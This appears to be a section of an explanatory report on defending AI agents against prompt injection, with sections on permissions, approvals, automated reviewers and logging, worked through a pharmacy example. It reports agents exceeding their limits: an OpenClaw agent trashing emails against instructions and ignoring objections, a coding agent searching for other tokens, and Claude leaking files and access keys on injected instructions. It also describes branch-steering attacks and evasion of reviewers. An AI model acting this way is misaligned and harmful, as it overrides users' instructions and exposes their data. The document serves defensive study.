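AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps. Whenever the agent requests a tool call, AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused the request by running the model again with the same instructions and past actions, but with the outside text rewritten to sound less like an order. Another model does this rewriting by turning anything that looks like a tool call into an ordinary description and changing "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, such as a claim that a payment is required to finish the task.

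AttriGuard then compares the two sets of requested calls. If the original call appears again with the same arguments, the host executes it. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the tool doesn't appear in the second run, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning.

In the pharmacy example, the rewritten email would still report the late delivery, so the model would probably request the calendar again. But the instruction to forward the patient list would become "the text states that the patient list should be forwarded", so the model would be unlikely to follow it.

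AttriGuard reduced the success of AgentDojo's standard attacks to 0% on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Without attacks, Gemini completed 67.4% of tasks with AttriGuard, up from 57.6% without it, while Llama completed 54.3%, down from 59.8%. With AttriGuard, a task took 32 seconds on Gemini and 41 on Llama, about three times as long as with no defense but much less time than with CaMeL.

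AttriGuard gives no guarantee, because the model still reads the hostile text and the attacker can try to get past the second run too. He et al. therefore built attack software designed around how each defence worked and allowed it 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It beat AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. It beat MELON, another defence that runs the model twice, in 82.0% of cases with Gemini, although none of the fixed attacks in that sample had succeeded against MELON.

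The AgentDojo tests left out 4 of 96 tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. In these, either the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer or the user had let outside text decide what to do. If the pharmacist tells the agent to do whatever the supplier asks by email, AttriGuard can't separate the user's wishes from the sender's. A run started by an email partly shares this problem, because a false request from a supplier can fit the broad standing instructions and survive the second run.

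### Planning for a screen in advance

Fixed plans are much harder to use for screens than for email, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes one large program with branches for situations that might come up, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks that description against the planner's prediction, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. If the program needs to press Save, the quarantined model supplies the button's coordinates.

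CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while those for computer tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of each plan consists of alternatives that a given run never uses.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, the older benchmark of short desktop tasks. They first recorded which tasks three agents could complete without protection, then gave the same tasks to the protected versions:

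| Model that reads the screen | Tasks it completed unprotected | Completed with protection, first attempt | Completed with protection, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

According to the paper's summary, the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure allows five attempts and assumes that somebody can tell which one succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected Claude completed only 28% of the tasks. Repeated attempts are also riskier in real use than in a test, because a failed one might leave a half-finished order on the supplier's website. The researchers also limited the unprotected Claude to 15 steps per task. With that limit it scored 37.7%, compared with a published score of 58.1% for 50 steps.

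The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small open models. UI-TARS scored 29.0% with protection and 24.4% without it, but the protected version had three attempts at each task. On its first attempt, the protected version completed 51 of the 339 tasks that software can grade, compared with 60 for the unprotected version. That is a fairly small loss for a planner that can't see the screen.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES had similar success rates but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

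Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the planner, so newer models may narrow the gap, though longer tasks might widen it again. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, a message arrives halfway through and changes the instructions, and a planner would have to prepare a branch for that message before the task begins.

### Choosing the wrong branch

Plans with branches are vulnerable to *branch steering*, in which false information on the screen makes the agent take a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their planner routinely includes a step to close cookie notices, so the quarantined model found the fake one and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's website. Every tool call was in the plan, so control-flow integrity didn't prevent the attack.

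One attempted remedy was to compare the screenshot with the page's source, which exposed the fake notice in simple advertisements but failed with more elaborate ones. Another used a second model to check the first, but it couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking harmless clicks.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click, such as `click(940, 578)`, might open a menu or pay an invoice. In response, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues developed COBRA, which checks the web request that a click produces (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). Before the agent reads anything, COBRA gives each branch a list of permitted websites. If the user has approved a description of a site's operations, COBRA can also limit what the agent does there. In the pharmacy, the branch for ordering vaccine could allow requests only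 to the supplier's order page, with a quantity of twenty and the pharmacy's own delivery address. A false price on the page might still affect whether the agent orders, but a fake button couldn't send the vaccine elsewhere.

The same researchers created a benchmark of 101 tasks, on which branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a design with a planner and a quarantined model, and in none against COBRA. COBRA succeeded on harmless tasks 97% as often as that design did, and it raised four false alarms in 138 harmless runs. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks a limit set for that branch, so it measures how well COBRA enforces its limits more than whether those limits are right. COBRA also can't check actions that send no web request, such as deleting a file in a desktop program.

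### Changing the plan during a run

If no branch fits, the agent has to stop or make a new plan, and basing that plan on outside text gives the attacker another chance. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether a proposed change is safe if it sees only a short, structured description of the change. For example, the model might see "add one call to `list_events`, read-only" without the email that prompted it. They present this as a direction for research and haven't tested it.

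*Kaer* (2026) restricts the feedback further. The system starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when part of the work fails. The part that failed can report only a reason from a fixed list, and the planner repairs the unfinished steps with a fixed set of changes. For the pharmacy's order, the list might include "out of stock", "login expired" and "page not found". A website could falsely report that the vaccine was out of stock, and the agent might turn to the pharmacy's second supplier. But the website couldn't suggest a supplier of its own, because none of the listed reasons can include a name.

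Some decisions are unclear even without an attack. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a summary of all urgent emails. What counts as urgent depends on the user, so even a perfect model would sometimes need clarification.

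## Permissions and human approval

An agent can misuse only the access it has. The mail provider grants access to the mailbox, and the pharmacy decides how much of that access the agent gets and which actions need a person's approval.

### How the host gets into the mailbox

The pharmacist could give the host application the mailbox password, but the host could then do anything the pharmacist can. Most large services offer OAuth instead, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. It usually works like this:

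1. The host opens the mail provider's login page in the pharmacist's browser, with a web address that names the host and the access it wants.
2. The pharmacist signs in on the provider's own page, reads the list of requested access and agrees. The host never receives the password.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code.
4. The host sends the code to the provider, with proof that it started the sequence, and gets an *access token*, a long string that works as a temporary key.
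5. The host attaches the token to each request, and the mail server checks that the token covers the operation.

The provider's answer in the fourth step might be:

```json
{
  "access_token": "a long random string",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "another long random string",
  "scope": "mail.read calendar.read"
}
```

A *scope* is a named kind of access. With these two scopes, the mail server rejects any request to send an email, even if the model generates one. The access token expires after an hour, and the host then uses the refresh token to get a new one without involving the pharmacist. A stolen access token works for an hour at most, but a stolen refresh token may work for months, so the host has to guard the refresh token more carefully. The pharmacist can cancel the access without changing the password.

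The host adds the token after the model has requested a tool, so tokens can stay out of the model's context. Otherwise, a hostile email could get the model to repeat them in a reply. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox if they never enter it. In Claude Duet, a separate service adds the tokens for connected apps, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). For other websites, the user types the password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to the agent's browser. The password manager 1Password offers a similar arrangement, in which the user approves a login and 1Password fills in the page.

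### The confused deputy

Hiding the token prevents its theft, but the agent can still use it for the wrong person. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

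Indirect prompt injection often makes an agent a confused deputy, but this can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a new technician at the pharmacy has no login for the mailbox but can write to the agent in the staff chat. The technician asks what the accountant wrote about wages, and the agent searches the mailbox and answers. The mail server accepts the request because the token is valid and covers reading. The token identifies the pharmacist's account and the host application, but not the technician.

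The host can prevent this by checking who made the request and applying that person's rights. The technician's question would then fail, and a stranger's email would carry no rights. Applying the right person's rights is harder when the agent combines several people's text in one run, so some designs track where each piece of data came from.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes the same weakness between hosts and MCP servers. The server relies on the host to send only vetted requests, and the host relies on the server to limit what the server's tools can do. The draft, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, says servers should treat every argument of a tool call as untrusted.

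### Least privilege in the pharmacy

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. For the mailbox, the pharmacy has roughly four levels to choose from:

| Access | What it adds | What could go wrong with the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Finding the late delivery | The agent misreports an email |
| Read and draft | Preparing a reply to the supplier | The pharmacist sends a bad draft |
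| Read, draft and send | Answering at the weekend | The agent sends private data to a stranger |
| Read, draft, send and delete | Clearing out old newsletters | The agent removes an email that the pharmacy needs |

The provider's scopes don't always match these levels. Gmail's scope for composing mail covers sending as well as drafting. Microsoft separates the two, but its scope for drafting also lets a program delete messages. The pharmacy therefore has to enforce "drafts only" in the connector, by giving the model a `create_draft` tool and no tool for sending or deleting.

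This works only if the agent can't get the token another way. An agent with a shell on the same computer might find the token in a file and call the mail service directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a coding agent's login failed and it started searching settings files for other tokens, although nobody had attacked it.

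Read access and write access can also need separate consent. When Anthropic let Claude send email and change calendars through Microsoft 365 in July 2026, administrators had to agree to the wider permissions and switch on the new tools, but reading worked as before, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

Access can also end with the task. If the pharmacist asks the agent to order twenty doses, the host could get a token for placing orders, use it for that run and then discard it. Similarly, Anthropic gives Cowork, its agent for office work, a token with reduced rights for each session, and can cancel that token without logging the user out.

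A permission can also cover more than the person who granted it realised. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account in the workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic then changed the filter to allow only requests that carry the session's token. If the pharmacy lets its agent visit the supplier's website to check stock, the permission also covers the site's contact form.

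### Authorization in the July 2026 revision of MCP

An agent with several MCP servers may deal with several login services, and an attacker could control one of them. In a *mix-up attack*, the attacker's service tricks the host into sending it a one-time code issued by a legitimate service. The attacker can then try to exchange the code for a token that gives access to the pharmacist's mailbox.

Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, login services should include their name when they return a code, and hosts must check the name before using the code. Hosts must also keep each login service's credentials separate and never use them with another service. In a smaller change, programs on a user's own computer now state their type when they register, because login services had been rejecting their return addresses.

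The revision deprecated automatic registration. A host can instead publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identifier, so the login service can look up the description.

These changes make it harder for the wrong program to get a token, but they don't affect what the agent does with a token it obtained properly, so they don't stop a confused deputy.

### How an approval works

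The host sorts each tool call into one of three groups before it executes anything. In its Claude apps, Anthropic calls these "always allow", "needs approval" and "block". If a call needs approval, the host saves it, pauses the run and shows the user a request. If the user agrees, the host executes the call and returns the result to the model. If the user declines, the model receives a refusal and can try something else.

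An approval request should show the exact arguments of the call, not the model's description of them. A model fooled by a hostile email might describe a message as "reply to supplier" when it is addressed to a stranger. Mistral's help page for its agent, *Safety and approvals*, tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination. The host must then execute exactly the call the user saw. If a pharmacist approves a call for twenty doses and the model then changes the quantity to two hundred, the host should ask for approval again.

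An approval can cover one action or many. According to Anthropic, "Allow this action" in its browser extension covers a single step, while "Always allow actions on this site" covers everything the agent later does there. The second option saves time, but a pharmacist who chooses it while the agent is checking stock on a supplier's website has also allowed it to place orders there.

The host also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. It should let the request expire, and ask again with current details if the action still makes sense. Suppose the agent asks on Saturday evening to order vaccine from a second supplier. If the host treated silence as agreement, an attacker could get an order approved by writing to the agent at the weekend. If the request stayed open until Monday, the pharmacist might approve an order whose price had since changed. The host can also send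 urgent requests to a second person. The agent should not need approval to phone the pharmacist about a warm refrigerator.

### The rules of Claude Duet and Dots

Anthropic has described Duet's rules in some detail. The table follows Help Net Security's account:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sending a potentially sensitive message or deleting information | The user has to approve |
| Making a payment or creating an account | The user has to approve every time |
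| Sharing health or financial details | The user has to consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent |
| Sharing passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers | Duet has instructions to refuse, even if the user asks |
| Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts or accessing someone else's account | Duet may not do it, even with approval |

Reports differ on how many emails need approval. International Business Times writes that Duet asks before sending messages in general and before signing documents. By that account, the pharmacy would have to approve every note to the supplier, rather than only those with patient details.

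The approval request is handled outside the model, so a web page that takes over the agent can't answer it. One automated check compares each action with what the user wanted, and another looks for private information in outgoing messages. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, purchases go through a virtual card, so neither the shop nor the agent gets the real card number.

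Barring an action even when the user approves it makes sense if one careless tap could empty an account, but this limit is specific to Duet and doesn't apply to Claude models in general. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood, a US stockbroker, lets customers connect Claude and other agents to a separate investment account, where the agents can trade on their own. Customers get a notice of every trade and bear all the losses, which are limited to the money in that account.

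OpenAI's Dots also has approval steps for sensitive actions, according to International Business Times. The settings for apps connected to ChatGPT, which are only a rough guide to how Dots works, include "Always ask", which requires approval even for reading, and "Allow read actions". OpenAI says these settings don't change the permissions the app's provider has granted. If the pharmacist chose "Always ask" for a mailbox with full access, the token would still allow everything in it to be deleted, and only ChatGPT's own software would prevent that.

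### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. The percentage alone can't prove that, because attentive users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve requests they should have refused, which would require planting bad requests among the real ones.

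Other evidence supports Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without asking permission roughly twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more often while it works. Many seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had set Codex to allow every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything.

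The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access and allowed changes only in the project's folder, permission requests fell by 84%. The pharmacy could similarly let the agent read, search and draft freely, and require approval only for sending messages and placing orders.

Approval doesn't help if somebody has deceived the user. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. One of its steps told Claude to send the employee's access keys to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when the company repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer whether or not the user or the model detected the deception.

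### Automated reviewers

Companies have started to replace some human approvals with checks by a second model. Anthropic's version, auto mode, is the default in recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. Safe actions, such as reading files, go through without review. Other actions get a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reasons about anything the first one flagged.

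The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the tools' results keeps hostile text away from it, and leaving out the agent's own explanations means that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
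| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work isn't consent to overwrite its history.

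At these rates, if an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and ten dangerous ones, the reviewer blocks 40 of the harmless calls and lets two of the dangerous ones through. The reviewer is much better than no review, but Anthropic says it may be worse than a person who reads every request carefully.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

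OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included attempts to delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. The two companies used different tests, so their error rates can't be compared. Testers also found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and the company doesn't offer it as a guarantee.

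Both sets of results come from coding. Duet also uses Anthropic's reviewer, according to The Indian Express, but Duet works with email and calendars, where the error rates may differ. When an email starts a run, there may also be no user message for the reviewer to compare with the agent's actions.

If a reviewer keeps refusing the agent's actions, the agent may be stuck or under attack. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If it is running where nobody can answer, it ends the run instead.

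### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email, though no attacker was involved. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the context, so the host replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. Yue says the summary lost her instruction to wait, but the agent still had the task of clearing the inbox.

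The agent wrote afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", although headlines described this as deleting Yue's inbox. Archived emails remain in the account, and most mail services keep trashed ones for some weeks. The agent didn't specify which emails it had trashed and which it had archived, and a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence. Yue's screenshots do include a command labelled as moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except for emails on a list to keep.

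Yue wrote "do not do that" and other objections, but the agent continued until she ended its processes on the computer. Another user replied that the word "stop" would have ended the run, according to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*. If so, the host recognised only that word as a command and passed everything else to the model as ordinary text. A stop button that works directly on the host would avoid this problem, because users would not have to guess the right word in an emergency.

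According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent then saved the rule in its memory file, which survives such summaries. That fixes the cause Yue identified, but a rule in a memory file is still text that the model can fail to follow. With read-only access, the agent could have made the same suggestions, but the mail service would have blocked any attempt to move an email. An approval step in the host would also have worked, because the host keeps its settings even when the model's context is full.

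### Undo, delayed sending and logs

A stop button can't reverse what the agent has already done. Mistral warns users to treat an action as complete once it has reached the other system. The pharmacy can therefore limit the agent to operations that are easy to reverse, such as archiving email but not deleting it, or moving messages to the trash but not emptying the trash. Some effects may remain even after a change is undone. If the agent deletes Wednesday's appointments, the pharmacist can restore them in the calendar, but eighteen patients may already have received cancellation notices.

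Email is difficult to take back once it arrives. Mail programs that offer "undo send" usually wait a few seconds before sending. The host can do the same with a longer delay, for example by holding the agent's messages for ten minutes and showing them to the pharmacist. This takes less effort than approving each message, but it doesn't protect the pharmacy when nobody is checking, such as at the weekend.

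A log doesn't prevent anything, but it helps the pharmacy find out what happened and whom to tell. Syed recommends that servers record each tool call in a form that shows who made it. A useful entry might be:

```
2026-10-05 08:14  run r-118, started by email m-2304
send_email to orders@supplier.example, message d-77
approved by: pharmacist, 08:13
```

Each log entry has to include what started the run, because otherwise a leak can look like normal work. Anthropic notes that after hostile text has redirected an agent, the log contains only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. The log may contain patients' details, so the pharmacy has to protect it and delete old entries.

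### The website's permission

The pharmacist can let the agent use the pharmacy's account on a shopping site, but the site's owner can still block the agent. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse shortly after its launch, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express. Amazon's chief executive has said the company is in talks with other firms that want their agents to shop. Yelp and Delta Air Lines have also reportedly moved to block agents because of data scraping and breaches of their terms of service, according to International Business Times.

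Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose AI agent shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon argued that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary browser, ignored requests to stop and put customers' data at risk. It also argued that a company that makes purchases for others should identify itself and respect a shop's refusal. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to use the site as the customer, and that Amazon objected because it wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

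In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Comet had probably entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that their permission alone wasn't enough. An appeals court put her order on hold soon afterwards. Both decisions came early in the case, so neither settled the law.

Each side has a reasonable point. If a person may hire an assistant to shop for them, it seems odd that a shop could ban a software assistant from doing the same. But a shop has to deal with fraud and mistaken orders, and it can't handle them well without knowing which visitors are agents. Both companies also have money at stake, since whoever controls the agent can influence what the customer buys.

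JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America let outside agents read account data but have restricted them in payments, according to Exame's *Claude Personal Finance* (2026). Exame points out that the restrictions protect customers from fraud and banks from liability disputes, but also preserve the banks' control over the customer relationship.

A supplier could block the pharmacy's agent on the morning the pharmacy needs to reorder vaccine. An agent that disguised itself as a person might get through, but the supplier could then close the pharmacy's account. It would be safer to ask the supplier beforehand whether it accepts orders from agents, and to keep its telephone number.
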